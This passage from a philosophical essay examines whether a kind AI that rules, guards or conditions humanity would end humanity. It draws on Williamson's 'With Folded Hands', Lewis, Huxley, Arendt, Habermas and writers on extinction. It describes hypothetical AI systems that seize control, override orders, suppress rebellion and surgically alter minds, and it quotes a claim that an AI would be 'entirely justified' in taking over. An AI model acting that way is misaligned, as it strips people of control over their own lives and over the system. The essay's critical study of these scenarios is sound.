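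Krook's claim about compensation for lost autonomy is ambiguous. Suppose a woman loses a hand while pulling her son out of a fire. She would do it again, but she still regrets losing the hand, so in one sense saving her son does not compensate for it. If Krook means that lost autonomy always leaves something to regret, he is probably right, but the same is true of many losses that nobody would call existential. He may instead mean that the exchange could *never* be worth making, which is a much stronger claim.

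On that stronger reading, the claim seems false for individuals. Suppose an AI can cure a woman's dying daughter, but only if the woman lets it run her life from then on. Many parents would agree to this, and they would not be mistaken about the value of autonomy.

Krook might reply that a mother can sign away her own autonomy but not anybody else's. This seems to be his best defence. If the AI offered to end famine and cancer in return for ruling humanity forever, the people alive now might think the offer worth accepting, but they would also be accepting it for everyone born later. But this is an objection to their right to agree to the bargain, and it would apply even if the bargain were good.

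Smaller bargains are worth making. Krook himself cites insurance data showing that Waymo's driverless cars led to 88 per cent fewer claims for property damage and 92 per cent fewer for bodily injury than human drivers. Most people would give up driving for that. Krook can accept this and still say that no reward would justify giving up everything, just as a farmer might sell any one of her fields at a fair price but refuse to sell the farm. He worries that people will make one small bargain after another until they have given up everything.

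### Guardians and judges

Krook imagines an AI that puts the whole human race under a conservatorship. In a conservatorship, a judge gives a guardian power over an adult's money, property and personal decisions because the adult cannot manage them.

His example is the singer Britney Spears, whose father controlled her affairs from 2008 to 2021, although she was well enough to tour the world and choreograph dances for much of that time. In June 2021 she told a judge, "I just want my life back." Krook thinks her case shows how disempowering it is to have someone else make all your decisions, even in your own interest. But Spears told the judge that the arrangement was abusive, so her case can't show what it is like to live under a guardian who decides well.

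The comparison also fails because courts appoint a guardian only when an adult cannot protect her own interests, and then only as a last resort. It isn't enough that someone else would make better decisions, since most adults would then qualify for a guardian. Krook's AI is much wiser than the people it looks after, but this does not make them incompetent.

Krook himself writes that the AI would be "entirely justified" in taking over, because we would make worse decisions. Perhaps he is only following the other side's reasoning to its conclusion. If he means it, he has to give up either this claim or the claim that no reward can compensate for lost autonomy.

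A human guardian also answers to a court, which can end the arrangement, as a judge did with the Spears conservatorship in November 2021. On Pettit's account, a guardian whom somebody can dismiss is much less of a master. If an AI were the guardian of all humanity, there would be nobody outside its guardianship to hear an appeal.

Parents are a better model of kind rule than conservators, and some critics of republicanism have used them as a counterexample. Young children are subject to their parents' arbitrary power, yet the relationship is usually very good for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that a relationship can be valuable as a whole even if some parts of it are not. Children's rights improved childhood by limiting what parents could do, and few people think they spoiled family life.

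We can test a kind machine's rule in the same way, by asking whether it would be worse if people could appeal against the machine's decisions. If the hospitals and harvests would be just as good, there is no reason to leave the machine's power unchecked. If they would be worse, because people would sometimes win foolish appeals, then the machine's subjects have to weigh their freedom against their health. Republicans generally treat freedom from domination as one good among several, and they have not settled how much it should count against the others.

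Parents are also supposed to make themselves unnecessary. If Krook is right about lost skills, his AI would instead make people more dependent on it. Even if people were competent when it took over, their descendants might really need a guardian a few generations later.

### Robots that forbid all risk

Krook imagines a self-driving car that will do anything to prevent harm. It refuses to take you to your best friend's birthday party on a rainy Sunday night. Jack Williamson's 1947 science fiction story "With Folded Hands" describes a whole society run on this principle.

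Williamson's robots, the humanoids, have a Prime Directive: "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm". They arrive in the town where Underhill sells more primitive robots and soon put him out of business. Then they take over his house. They fit doors that only a humanoid can open and stop his wife from cooking, because knives and stoves are dangerous. His daughter gives up the violin because she will never play as well as they do.

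Underhill's lodger, Sledge, turns out to have invented the humanoids. He tries to destroy the distant machine that controls them, but fails. The humanoids operate on his brain, and he wakes up cheerful and no longer believes that he invented them. Underhill, terrified that they will operate on him too, assures them that he is perfectly happy.

Krook's claim that captives are never truly happy fits Underhill, who is lying when he says he is happy. It fits Sledge less well. He seems to be really happy, but the humanoids cut out part of his mind to make him so.

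Carter and Kramer could easily explain what is wrong with this town, because the humanoids interfere with everything. It is harder to say whether the humanoids *dominate* anyone. The Prime Directive is public and they never break it, so on Lovett's definition their power may not be arbitrary, at least if "harm" has a settled meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a similar community, where known rules and fair procedures regulate life down to the smallest detail. People there are largely free from arbitrary power but have hardly any choices. Most of us would not want to live there, which suggests that we mind interference itself as well as domination.

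On Pettit's definition, the humanoids have arbitrary power because the people under it cannot control it. The humanoids are supposed to obey, but they refuse any order that would expose anyone to harm, including an order to leave.

### Does a master need a will?

Flórez Quintero and García Duque (2024) argue in *Is the Fear that Machines Might Become our Masters Philosophically Well Grounded?* that a machine could not be anybody's master. They distinguish a weak sense of domination from a strong one. In the weak sense, machines dominate us if we depend on them or if they are better than us at things like lifting weights and playing chess. Machines already dominate us in this sense. In the strong sense, machines would have absolute control over us, including our beliefs and desires. Flórez Quintero and García Duque think this is physically impossible and leads to contradictions.

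Their physical argument is that absolute control requires total efficiency, which the laws of thermodynamics rule out because every machine loses some energy to things like friction. But efficiency here means the share of a machine's energy that it turns into useful work, and control does not depend on that. For example, a padlock can keep a prisoner in a cell for thirty years without using any energy.

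A more basic problem is that mastery, as republicans understand it, fits neither sense. Davus's owner may be worse than Davus at everything and has no control over Davus's beliefs, but he is still his master. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on domination, it is generally accepted that domination comes in degrees and does not require total power.

Flórez Quintero and García Duque consider domination by degrees, but argue that machines would still need complete control over our ability to make decisions, or we would decide to stop them. They mention one exception, in which the machines let us become discontented and want to be free, but control enough of our circumstances to put down any rebellion. Most human masters have ruled this way. Flórez Quintero and García Duque object that such machines would need human passions such as malice. But the humanoids have no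 such passions, and they stop every rebellion because rebellions are dangerous.

Flórez Quintero and García Duque also argue that machine masters would need their own energy supply, consciousness, a will, and components that did not corrode in damp air. Energy is not a serious obstacle, since slave owners have always relied on slaves to grow their food. Corrosion is not a serious obstacle either, if people or other machines do the repairs.

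The argument about the will is better. According to an older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on domination, masters choose how to use their power, and the people they dominate typically have cause to resent them. A flood can ruin a village as thoroughly as an army can, but it makes little sense to resent a river. If a machine has no more will than a river, people might be at its mercy without having a master.

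But a will in this sense doesn't require consciousness or a desire to reproduce. Pettit sets a low standard for agency. In *Group Agency* (2011), he and Christian List describe a small robot that moves around a table and sets fallen cylinders upright. They count it as a simple agent because it represents its surroundings and acts to bring about a goal. They also count companies and states as agents. If a company without feelings can be the master of its workers, a machine's lack of feelings doesn't rule it out as a master.

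The cylinder robot is no one's master, because it has no power over anybody. The humanoids have plenty of power, but how they use it is not clearly "up to" them, since they cannot help following the Prime Directive. It is also hard to call Sledge, who wrote the directive, their real master, because he is their victim too and they would go on obeying it after his death. The town is a little like an estate bound by a dead man's will, except that no court can change the directive.

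The humanoids are probably best described as masters, because they form plans, react to resistance, and decide for themselves what counts as harm. An owner whose upbringing had made him incapable of cruelty would still own Davus. Someone who disagrees could say that a machine with a fixed goal leaves people powerless but not dominated. On that view, people might have less reason to feel insulted, but they would be no better off.

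### Could the captives know?

Flórez Quintero and García Duque's other main argument imagines a future in which machines have taken us to the distant planet Kepler 452b, where the laws of thermodynamics do not apply and the machines implant all our thoughts. Suppose you think, "The machines dominate us." If you thought this freely, the machines do not control all your thoughts, so it is false that they dominate you totally. If they implanted the thought, it is true, but you do not *know* it, because it did not reach you through the right sort of causal connection with the world. Flórez Quintero and García Duque conclude that the idea of total domination is incoherent.

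This does not seem to be a contradiction. The thought is false if it is free and true if the machines implanted it, but it can't be both free and implanted. At most, it follows that nobody under total domination could know about it, which doesn't make such domination impossible. Nobody can know that she is in a dreamless sleep while she is in one, but people sleep dreamlessly every night.

They hope their argument will cure the fear of machines, as Epicurus tried to cure the fear of death by arguing that we will not be there to experience it. If machines ever dominated us completely, we could not know it or even think it coherently. But people reasonably fear severe dementia, even though they may not know they have it. The argument also offers no comfort about a kind machine that leaves its subjects' thoughts alone, because they would know that it ruled them.

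### Well-kept animals

Krook quotes a remark that *Life* magazine attributed to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky in 1970: "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." The English writer Samuel Butler, then a sheep farmer in New Zealand, had described a similar future in 1863 in "Darwin among the Machines", a letter to a Christchurch newspaper. He suggested that machines were evolving much faster than animals and that humans were doing the work of natural selection for them. In time, he wrote, people would become to machines "what the horse and the dog are to man".

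Butler was half joking, but he argued that this might not be so bad. People generally treat their horses and dogs kindly, and he thought machines would have even more reason to treat us well, because they would need us to feed them, repair them and build new ones. He expected that humans would survive and would probably be better off tame than wild.

Then he called for every machine to be destroyed. If anyone replied that this was impossible, he wrote, that only proved our servitude had already begun.

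His reason for expecting kindness holds only while machines need us. Farmers kept millions of horses when horses pulled ploughs, and far fewer once they had tractors. Krook's AI needs nothing from people, so its kindness would have to come from its alignment.

Butler's comparison suggests a way that tame humans might be extinct, though he did not claim that they would be. The last aurochs, the wild ancestor of domestic cattle, died in Poland in 1627. Biologists count the animal as extinct, although more than a billion of its descendants are alive today. They are generally well fed and far more numerous than aurochs ever were.

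However, the first aurochs that farmers penned were still aurochs, no matter how well they were kept. It took many generations of breeding to turn them into cows. If the comparison holds, a kind master would not end humanity just by ruling it. The machines would also have to choose what the next generation would be like, as the farmers did.

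## Conditioned people: Lewis, Huxley and Arendt

In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), a set of three lectures, the writer C. S. Lewis imagines rulers who reshape their descendants, much as farmers turned aurochs into cattle by choosing which animals bred. The rulers use selective breeding and a perfected psychology to produce people who want whatever the rulers choose for them. They don't have to lock these people up or deceive them with a simulation. Lewis thinks neither these people nor the rulers would still be human.

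### Power over the people who come later

Lewis starts from the phrase "man's conquest of nature" and takes the aeroplane, the wireless and the contraceptive as examples. Whoever owns the aeroplanes can refuse to carry other people, or can bomb them. Governments can fill the wireless with propaganda. A generation that uses contraception decides which later people will exist. Lewis argues that in each case what we call humanity's power over nature is really a power some people have over others.

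Lewis argues that each generation shapes the next but also rebels against the one before, which limits how long anyone's influence lasts. He then imagines that one generation, perhaps in the thirtieth century, learns to make its descendants exactly as it pleases. Everyone born afterwards would be weaker, even if they inherited wonderful machines, because their ancestors would already have decided how they would use those machines. Only a few hundred members of that generation, whom Lewis calls the Conditioners, would make the choices.

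This part of the argument doesn't depend on a theory of morality, but it does assume that the conditioning works. Engineers who dam a valley limit what their grandchildren can do there, but if they also teach their grandchildren engineering, the dam can be removed. Growing power over nature is certain to leave later generations weaker only if it includes power over what those generations want.

Lewis next asks how the Conditioners would choose. He says earlier teachers handed on moral standards that they had received and also had to obey. He uses the Chinese word *Tao* for these standards, which he finds in Confucius, the Stoics, the Bible and elsewhere. The Conditioners, however, treat conscience as something they can manufacture. They have to decide whether the next generation will feel any sense of duty, and Lewis argues that their own sense of duty can't help them because it is one of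 the things they are deciding about. They can't appeal to the survival of the species either, since concern for posterity is another feeling they may keep or remove. They are left with their strongest impulse, which depends on things like heredity, digestion and the weather.

Lewis concludes that the Conditioners "are not men at all", and that the people they shape are "artefacts", though perhaps happy ones. This is close to the literal reading of the extinction argument, but Lewis puts more weight on recognising a moral order that nobody invented than on freedom. He connects freedom to that order by claiming that only a law above both rulers and ruled lets anyone obey without being a slave.

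### Does Lewis need an objective morality?

Lewis defends the *Tao* by arguing that we cannot get values from anywhere else. The fact that something would preserve society does not show that we ought to do it. Our instincts conflict, and we cannot use one of them to decide which to follow. He thinks people who reject traditional morality for the sake of posterity are keeping one part of it, the duty to descendants, while discarding another, the duty to parents.

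If, contrary to Lewis, values depend on what people care about, a conditioner could still care whether children suffer, even if she thought nothing outside human beings required her to. She would also know how to produce a generation that didn't care, but that knowledge need not stop her from caring, just as a piano teacher who knows how to make children love Bach can still love Bach herself.

Lewis could answer that her concern is then only a feeling, with no justification. But she can test one of her values against the others, for example by asking whether people with no sense of duty would look after the sick. Lewis allows moral reformers to do much the same. If he says that this puts her back inside the *Tao*, then his Conditioners are people who have given up every value at once, and he has not shown that learning to shape consciences would make anybody do that. The philosopher McConnell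 (2010), in *Genetic intervention and the parent-child relationship*, raises a similar objection, that Lewis seems to assume anyone who ignores the limit on tampering with human nature recognises no limits at all.

In notes on the book reproduced by Lewisiana, a website about Lewis, the novelist Ayn Rand complains that he equates being human with tradition. She also takes him to mean that people who choose their own values are artefacts, but he uses the word for people whose values somebody else chose. Her first complaint is fairer, at least about the Conditioners, since in Lewis's account they stop being human just by leaving the tradition behind.

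Even if morality is objective, that is not enough to establish Lewis's conclusion. Cruelty would still be wrong in a world where nobody could recognise that it was. To show that humanity has ended in that world, Lewis must also claim that being human consists in being able to recognise moral truths. A reader who rejects both objective morality and this account of being human can still accept Lewis's first step, and can object that a few people would have settled everyone else's aims without being accountable to them. If the conditioners were machines, they would have no humanity to lose, and the only question would be what had become of the people they shaped.

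### Huxley's contented castes

Huxley had already imagined a society of such people in *Brave New World* (1932). His World State grows babies in bottles, sorts them into castes from the clever Alphas down to the Epsilons, and conditions each caste to enjoy the life it will lead. A drug called soma relieves any remaining unhappiness.

Late in Huxley's novel, Mustapha Mond, one of the State's Controllers, explains the system to the Savage, a visitor who grew up outside it. Mond says people are happy because they get what they want and "never want what they can't get". He adds that an Alpha would go mad doing an Epsilon's work, but the Epsilon sacrifices nothing by doing it because he is already inclined to do it.

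The Savage asks why the State doesn't make everyone an Alpha. Mond replies that the Controllers once settled 22,000 Alphas on Cyprus and left them to govern themselves. Everyone schemed to avoid the dull jobs, and within six years they were fighting a civil war. After 19,000 had been killed, the survivors asked the Controllers to take over again. The State also tried a four-hour working day in Ireland, but people became restless and took more soma.

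The conditioning sometimes fails. Mond sends Alphas with ideas of their own to live on islands with other misfits, and says he supposes he would have to put them to death if there were no islands. When an Alpha called Bernard panics about being exiled, Mond's servants drag him out and sedate him. So the State still needs some force, though only against people it has failed to condition.

Mond is hard to fit into Lewis's account. He knows how the State produces consciences, and he makes its laws and breaks them when he likes. Yet he gave up physics, which he loved, to look after other people's happiness, explaining that "duty's duty". Lewis allows that the first Conditioners might be guided for a while by what remains of the old morality, and he could say this about Mond. A character in a novel can't show how real conditioners would behave, but Mond is believable, and Lewis needs to give a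 reason to think that Mond's successors could not be like him.

In a foreword written in 1946, Huxley predicted that a really efficient dictatorship would not have to coerce its slaves, "because they love their servitude". It would first have to make them economically secure. Then it would need better infant conditioning, a way of matching people to jobs, a harmless substitute for alcohol and, after some generations, eugenics. He had set the novel six hundred years in the future, but he now thought something like its society might arrive within a century.

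Huxley also regretted that the Savage could choose only between the World State and a harsh, superstitious village. If he rewrote the book, he would add a community of exiles who cooperated freely. The missing option matters to anyone who uses the novel as an argument, because Mond defends the State by claiming that people must choose between happiness and things like art and science. His evidence is a civil war in a colony that the Controllers themselves set up on Cyprus. A reader might prefer the State to the village or the colony, and still prefer Huxley's exiles to all three.

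### Sour grapes

If a good life is one in which people get what they want, the Epsilons seem to have it. The social theorist Jon Elster raises a problem for this view in *Sour Grapes* (1983). The title refers to the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. On a theory that counts only satisfied wants, the fox loses nothing if somebody keeps the grapes from him. But he thinks they are sour only because he believes he can't have them, so his opinion is a poor justification for keeping them out of reach. Elster calls wants that adjust to what is available *adaptive preferences*.

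Adaptive preferences are not always bad. *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) argues that many of them are fully rational, and that the person's own appraisal distinguishes the good ones from the bad. A soprano who loses her top notes may come to prefer teaching to performing. If she knows how her preference changed and is glad of it, it would be patronising to tell her that she really wants to be on stage.

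An Epsilon is a harder case because the State starves his brain of oxygen before he leaves the bottle, so he may not be able to appraise his wants at all. If he can, the State may have conditioned the appraisal too, which is the problem critics raised for Frankfurt's account of autonomy.

The philosopher David Enoch distinguishes two values that are both called autonomy. Roughly, nonalienation is living by commitments that are really one's own, and sovereignty is having the last word about one's life. An Epsilon does not seem alienated, because he has no objection to his work, but he isn't sovereign. Enoch also suggests that people may form adaptive preferences for the wrong kind of reason. For example, someone who can't reach the grapes has a good reason to stop thinking about them, but no reason to believe they are sour.

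Aesop's fox once wanted the grapes and might want them again if they were within reach. Huxley's Epsilon has only ever wanted what the State planned for him to want, and access to books would not change that. He also differs from the "happy slaves" of pro-slavery writing, many of whom ran away when they could. More options, and some time to get used to them, can often help people with adaptive preferences. But freeing an Epsilon might require remaking him, which would mean conditioning him again.

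### What the camps destroyed

Huxley's Epsilons are fictional, and the closest real attempt to remove people's power to act for themselves relied on terror rather than contentment. Hannah Arendt, a political theorist who fled Nazi Germany, argued in *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951) that the concentration camps served as laboratories for changing human nature. In her view, totalitarian rulers seek total domination, which requires eliminating *spontaneity*, the power to begin something new on one's own initiative. Even sincere supporters are dangerous to such rulers, because their support is also spontaneous and therefore unreliable.

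Arendt describes three stages in the destruction of a prisoner. The regime first destroys the legal person. Rozenberg Quarterly's *Hannah Arendt's Theory of Totalitarianism* explains that, in her account, the regime abolishes civil and political rights before total terror begins. The camps stood outside the ordinary penal system, so most prisoners' treatment had nothing to do with anything they had done. A burglar sent to a camp could be better off than an innocent prisoner, because he was at least there for some reason.

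The regime then destroys the moral person. It makes death in the camps anonymous, so that nobody can be remembered as a martyr. It also forces prisoners to choose between terrible options, so that no choice leaves them with a clear conscience. Arendt's example is a Greek mother whom the Nazis told to choose which of her three children they would kill.

Only the person's individuality remains, and with it spontaneity. The guards attacked individuality by packing people naked into cattle trucks, shaving their heads, dressing them alike and torturing them methodically. Arendt writes that the people left at the end only reacted, like puppets, and went to their deaths without resisting.

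It isn't clear whether Arendt thought the Nazis had achieved total domination or only aimed at it. *Hannah Arendt and the idea of total domination* (2010) finds her inconsistent on this. It argues that the concept does not capture the complexity of life in the camps, because prisoners went on helping one another and so their moral life survived. Prisoners also revolted at Treblinka in August 1943 and at Sobibor that October, and several hundred escaped, though the Germans caught and killed most of them. At Auschwitz, some of the prisoners whom the SS forced to work at the gas chambers wrote accounts of what they saw and buried them for strangers to find.

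A starving man who gives away some of his bread still has a moral life, and people who plan a revolt in a death camp have not lost the power to begin something. But survivors have pointed out a gap in this evidence. Primo Levi, who survived Auschwitz, wrote that people like him were not the true witnesses, because those who had reached the bottom had died or come back unable to speak. He described prisoners who no longer responded to almost anything. The revolts and the shared bread show that domination was not total for everyone in the camps, but it may still have been total for some.

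It is hard to say what even the prisoners Levi describes had permanently lost. Starvation and exhaustion could explain their silence, and most of them died before anyone could find out what might have returned. Other prisoners who were close to death when the camps were liberated recovered, and some of them raised families or gave evidence in court. The guards also had to keep up the terror every day, while Huxley's Controllers can leave the Epsilons to get on with their work. So the camps are weak evidence that a regime could permanently remove spontaneity from people who went on living, and even weaker evidence about people who were shaped from before birth and have never known another life.

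### Habermas on designed people

Arendt connected spontaneity with birth, because every newborn may start something that nobody expected. She called this "natality". The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas took up the idea in *The Future of Human Nature*, a book on genetics. In its main essay, *The Debate on the Ethical Self-Understanding of the Species*, he asks whether a person could still see her life as her own if her parents had chosen some of her genes to suit their preferences.

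Parents who want a musician can also send a child to piano lessons. Habermas thinks this differs from selecting her genes because upbringing works through communication. The child may be too young to follow her parents' reasons, but when she is older she can examine them, argue and break away. If her parents have selected her genes for musical talent and she would rather be a carpenter, she cannot argue with the genetic programme, which Habermas calls "mute".

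His other objection is that people can treat one another as equals only if no one's dependence on another person is irreversible. Unlike a pupil, who can become a teacher, a designed person can never design her designer. Habermas makes an exception for preventing serious disease, because doctors can assume that the future patient would agree.

He worries about how a person would see herself once she learned that somebody had planned her, but he does not assume that genes determine what people do. He admits that the person might just shrug and say "so what?" He also grants that she might not feel alienated if she came to share her parents' ambition, as people do in families where everyone becomes a doctor.

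This makes his first objection hard to apply to conditioning. The objection rests on cases in which someone is at odds with the plan that others made for her, but an Epsilon never is. A designer could meet the objection by making the child want to be a musician as well as giving her the talent. Only the objection about equality still applies, because the Epsilon can't change places with the Controllers, however contented he is.

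McConnell rejects both objections. He argues that some effects of upbringing can't be undone, while medicine may be able to alter some inherited traits. Every child depends on her parents in ways she can never reverse, and this doesn't stop them from being moral equals. He also thinks Habermas's argument is biased in favour of doing nothing. Habermas would say that parents chose wrongly if they gave their child an excellent memory and she regrets it, but not if they left her memory alone and she wishes it were better. Times Higher Education's *Will we be the authors of our lives?* says Habermas accepts that his argument would fail if an alteration gave the person more choices in life, and it calls his response to this point particularly weak.

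These replies work well for ordinary parents, whose children grow up, have children of their own and outlive them, but less well for a single designer of every generation. McConnell says that moral equality may require everyone to have a right to pursue society's various roles, and if machines designed all human beings, no human would ever have the designer's role.

### Upbringing or conditioning?

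Lewis and Habermas both face the objection that every generation shapes the next. Children don't choose their first language or their first ideas of right and wrong, and adults teach them how to behave without asking their consent. If getting our values from other people made us artefacts rather than human beings, everyone who has ever lived would be an artefact.

Lewis answers that a teacher has to obey what he teaches, while a conditioner does not. But a cult leader may sincerely obey every rule he drills into the children and still be controlling them. A cynic who doesn't care about honesty may also give excellent lessons on it because the school pays him to. Whether the teacher believes in the lesson therefore tells us little about what happens to the pupil.

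Habermas suggests a different distinction, between influence that works through reasons and influence that bypasses them. This is better, but some methods are hard to classify. Huxley's State uses words, but it plays its slogans to sleeping children thousands of times. A drug that helped a distracted boy concentrate would work directly on his brain, but it might let him follow an argument for the first time.

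It seems more promising to look at what people can do after they have been conditioned. John Stuart Mill's father planned his education in great detail and started him on Greek at three. McConnell reports that some of Mill's acquaintances considered him a "manufactured man" who could only repeat the opinions stamped on him. They changed their minds when they heard him discuss Wordsworth and Byron. Mill had examined what his father taught him, kept some of it and dropped the rest. Huxley's Epsilons cannot do this, and neither can Pereboom's Professor Plum if his programmers made sure he never reconsiders.

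On this test, upbringing and conditioning differ in degree, since nobody can revise everything. Mond says that each of us goes through life inside a bottle, and that the Alphas' bottles are only larger. He is right that everyone has limits, but that doesn't make the size of the bottle unimportant. A prison cell confines a person far more than a country does, though both have borders.

The test is hard to apply to people who could revise their values but never want to. One clue is how others respond when someone begins to doubt. A strict religious family may argue with a doubting daughter but finally let her go, whereas a conditioner gives her another dose. It also helps if the people who shape a child don't all answer to one authority. Lewis remarks that Plato and Locke had alarming plans for bringing up children, and that obstinate mothers, nurses and children saved us from them. A child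 with a devout mother, a sceptical uncle and a public library can draw on the other two when she questions any one of them.

Huxley's State can't condition everyone, because it needs people like Mond who understand what the conditioning is for and can change it when it goes wrong. Such a person could also decide to end it. Mond did forbidden research as a young man, and the Controllers let him choose between exile and joining them. A machine that did his job would make it possible to condition everyone.

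## When the species survives but humanity may not

If machines permanently conditioned everyone, *Homo sapiens* would still have as many living members as before. This would not be an extinction by the strict biological standard in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026). By that standard, even a catastrophe that killed billions of people, or one that left the survivors unable to have children, is not an extinction as long as somebody is alive.

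Biologists also use a looser term, calling a species functionally extinct when some members are still alive but it can no longer recover. The Pinta Island tortoise was functionally extinct during the forty years that Lonesome George, its last known member, lived at a research station in the Galápagos, because it was certain to die out. A captive human population that machines keep breeding isn't dying out, so if humanity has ended among the captives, it must be for some other reason.

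### Finneron-Burns's three cases

Finneron-Burns describes three cases in which she thinks humanity ends although people are still alive. In *Last Man Standing*, a catastrophe leaves perhaps one man and one woman. They can feed themselves and have children but can't rebuild the population. She suspects that most of us would ask what the point was.

The couple are in much the same position as George, so our reaction may only show that we think they have no future. Or it may show that two people cannot keep up a science or an orchestra. Either way, the survivors would probably describe themselves as what was left of humanity, and they may be right.

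In *The Stupid Virus*, an infection spreads across the Earth and removes people's ability to reason, so they can no longer use complex language, make art or do science. Finneron-Burns adds that people might lose their intelligence more slowly, by depending too much on technology. She thinks that without these abilities humans would not really differ from other animals.

In *Hell on Earth*, every human being lives a wretched life, perhaps because the climate has collapsed or a repressive government rules the world. The case is defined by wretchedness, even though it sounds the most like domination by machines. If the world government kept its subjects healthy and cheerful, they would be just as unfree, but the case would no longer be Hell on Earth.

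### What a thing is and what it is worth

Finneron-Burns distinguishes what constitutes humanity from what gives it value. A bronze statue stops existing when a foundry melts it down, while a kitchen knife that rusts still exists but loses what made it worth having.

Finneron-Burns thinks humanity in her cases is like the statue. She defines humanity as "human bodies with reason, culture, and flourishing" because this reflects what many people value about humanity and because she finds the definition's implications plausible. The two survivors are unlikely to flourish or make scientific or cultural progress. The victims of the virus have lost their intelligence, and the people in Hell on Earth do not flourish. By her definition, humanity has ended in all three cases.

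The verdict is most convincing for the virus. Flourishing seems more like the knife's sharpness than the statue's shape. Suppose a volcano ruined every harvest on Earth, and everyone was miserable for two years until the harvests recovered. On Finneron-Burns's definition, humanity would have gone extinct and come back. It would be more natural to say that humanity had survived two terrible years.

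Even in the virus case, she moves too quickly in one argument from a claim about value to a claim about existence. She quotes Derek Parfit on people who care much more about the sciences, the arts and moral progress than about the sum of happiness. She argues that such people should not prefer the virus to extinction, since both destroy what matters to them, and concludes that humans continue and humanity does not. But these people could agree that surviving with the virus would be no better than extinction and still think that humanity existed, in a worthless condition.

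Defining humanity by what people value also makes the definition too broad. A monk may think prayer is the most valuable thing humans do, and that no other animal can do it. If that made prayer part of the definition, humanity would go extinct when the last believer lost her faith. So a defender of the extinction argument cannot add freedom to the definition just because people value it.

She might argue instead that flourishing includes freedom, which would make captivity a version of Hell on Earth. But Davus, the slave who keeps bees, seems to flourish in some respects even though he is not free. And if flourishing is not part of what humanity is, captives could stop flourishing entirely without humanity ending.

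Reason is a better candidate, because people could hardly have sciences, laws or moral arguments without it. The literal reading therefore looks strongest if the freedom in question is part of reason, such as the ability to examine and change one's aims. Having no master would not qualify, because that is also true of wild animals such as wolves.

### Generations that start from nothing

*On the survival of humanity* (Frick, 2020) compares two reasons for wanting humanity to last. One is that there will be more happy lives if it does. The other is that humanity is valuable for its own sake, and that trying to sustain it is the appropriate response to that kind of value.

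Finneron-Burns describes a scenario from the end of Frick's paper in which human generations follow one another, but none knows that any earlier one existed, and each has to start from scratch. Frick allows that the species would live on, but he thinks much of what the word "humanity" stands for would be gone.

People in Frick's scenario lack a connection to one another, even if none of them is stupid, wretched or enslaved. A woman can't finish a proof that her grandmother began, or learn from a war that her grandfather fought. Frick counts a sense of history among humanity's special capacities, along with complex language, rational thought, sensitivity to moral reasons, and the ability to produce and appreciate art, music and scientific knowledge.

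This helps the extinction argument, because it suggests that a whole population can lose something essential while each person's mind works perfectly well. It also resembles the resets that Pryor guesses must happen in *The Matrix*. But the film's captives are better off than Frick's generations in one respect, because the machines modelled their world on a real century and their libraries presumably contain Homer and Darwin. If the resets happen, the captives can still inherit from people who died before the war with the machines, but they can't leave anything to people who live after the next reset.

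Frick says that a lot of humanity is lost, so some of it may remain. A generation starting from nothing might recover a good deal within its lifetime. For example, from the late 1970s, schools in Managua brought together deaf children who had grown up without a shared language, and within about a decade the children had created one.

### Extinction with successors

The philosopher Émile Torres says there are at least six types of human extinction. Torres (2023), in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, explains three of them:

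- *Terminal extinction* happens if *Homo sapiens* dies out forever.
- *Final extinction* happens if *Homo sapiens* dies out and leaves no successors.
- *Normative extinction* happens if we have successors, but they lack something that they ought to have.

The show notes for Futures Podcast's *Human Extinction w/ Dr. Émile P. Torres & Prof. Steve Fuller* also list *premature extinction*, which, as its name suggests, comes too soon.

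Suppose genetic engineers create a new species of cleverer, longer-lived people, and the last ordinary humans then die. This is a terminal extinction but not a final one. If the successors are machines with no conscious experience, someone who thinks nothing has value without consciousness will also call it a normative extinction. Torres gives the same description of a future in which a badly designed AI kills everyone and then makes paperclips forever.

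Torres uses these distinctions to criticise people in the technology industry who warn about human extinction but would be content for *Homo sapiens* to disappear if the right successors took over. As these people define "human extinction", the species could die out without it having happened. In *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* (2025), Torres adds that "I oppose human extinction" is meaningless until the speaker explains what she means by it.

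The argument about the Matrix requires humanity to go extinct while the species survives. Normative extinction doesn't fit this case, even though it involves the loss of something that matters, because it concerns our successors and the captives in the pods are members of our own species.

One could instead call the machines our successors. Edward II of England gave up his throne under pressure in January 1327 and his son succeeded him, but Edward lived on as a prisoner until September. Machines might similarly succeed humanity as rulers of the Earth while humanity still exists.

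People whom machines had bred and conditioned for many generations would fit the description better, since they might differ from us as much as a new species would. Even then, the label would not settle the argument, because what successors ought to have depends on whose values we use. Lewis would call this change a normative extinction, but Huxley's Controller Mustapha Mond could reply that these people had everything they needed.

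### Could humanity outlive the humans?

If humanity consists of capacities such as reason, it might survive in nonhuman beings. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, argue that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value. If climate change or incurable viruses were slowly wiping us out, they think we should try to pass that value on to humanoid robots that had learned our most important characteristics by imitating us. In their view, the robots should at least be conscious or rational.

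*AI Successors Worth Creating?*, a commentary on their article, doubts that successors without consciousness would be worth much. It suggests that few of us would want extra years of life as a kind of sleepwalker, even one who became superb at chess or the piano. It also describes a "benign" extinction, in which people turn into conscious machines, so humanity disappears but its members survive.

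This possibility is a problem for the extinction argument. If humanity is just reason and freedom, in whatever sort of body, then the free and rational machines in *The Matrix* are part of humanity. Humanity would survive in the machines that run the power station, so it would not be extinct.

Finneron-Burns avoids this result by including human bodies in her definition, so that humanity ends if machines replace us, however clever and happy the machines are. She borrows a distinction from Bernard Williams to explain why bodies should matter. Whether humans or robots write the symphonies may not matter from the point of view of the cosmos, but it can still matter to us that members of our own kind do.

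In *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, Sauchelli is not persuaded by appeals to kinship. He thinks that anyone who makes one should explain why kinship matters enough to guide decisions such as which policies to adopt. That is a fair demand if we are deciding whether to build artificial heirs, but it is less pressing if we only want to know what the word "humanity" covers. A family of bakers, for example, can say that a stranger who bakes well is not their cousin without first showing that kinship is important.

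### Organisms or minds?

Sauchelli starts by asking what sort of thing each of us is, rather than what we value about humanity. He considers two popular answers. According to *animalism*, we are human organisms. According to the *psychological approach*, we are minds or selves that could in principle be separated from our bodies.

If we are organisms, captivity does not threaten our existence. A body in a pod digests, grows and ages like any other, and would continue to even if a machine rewrote the person's desires every night.

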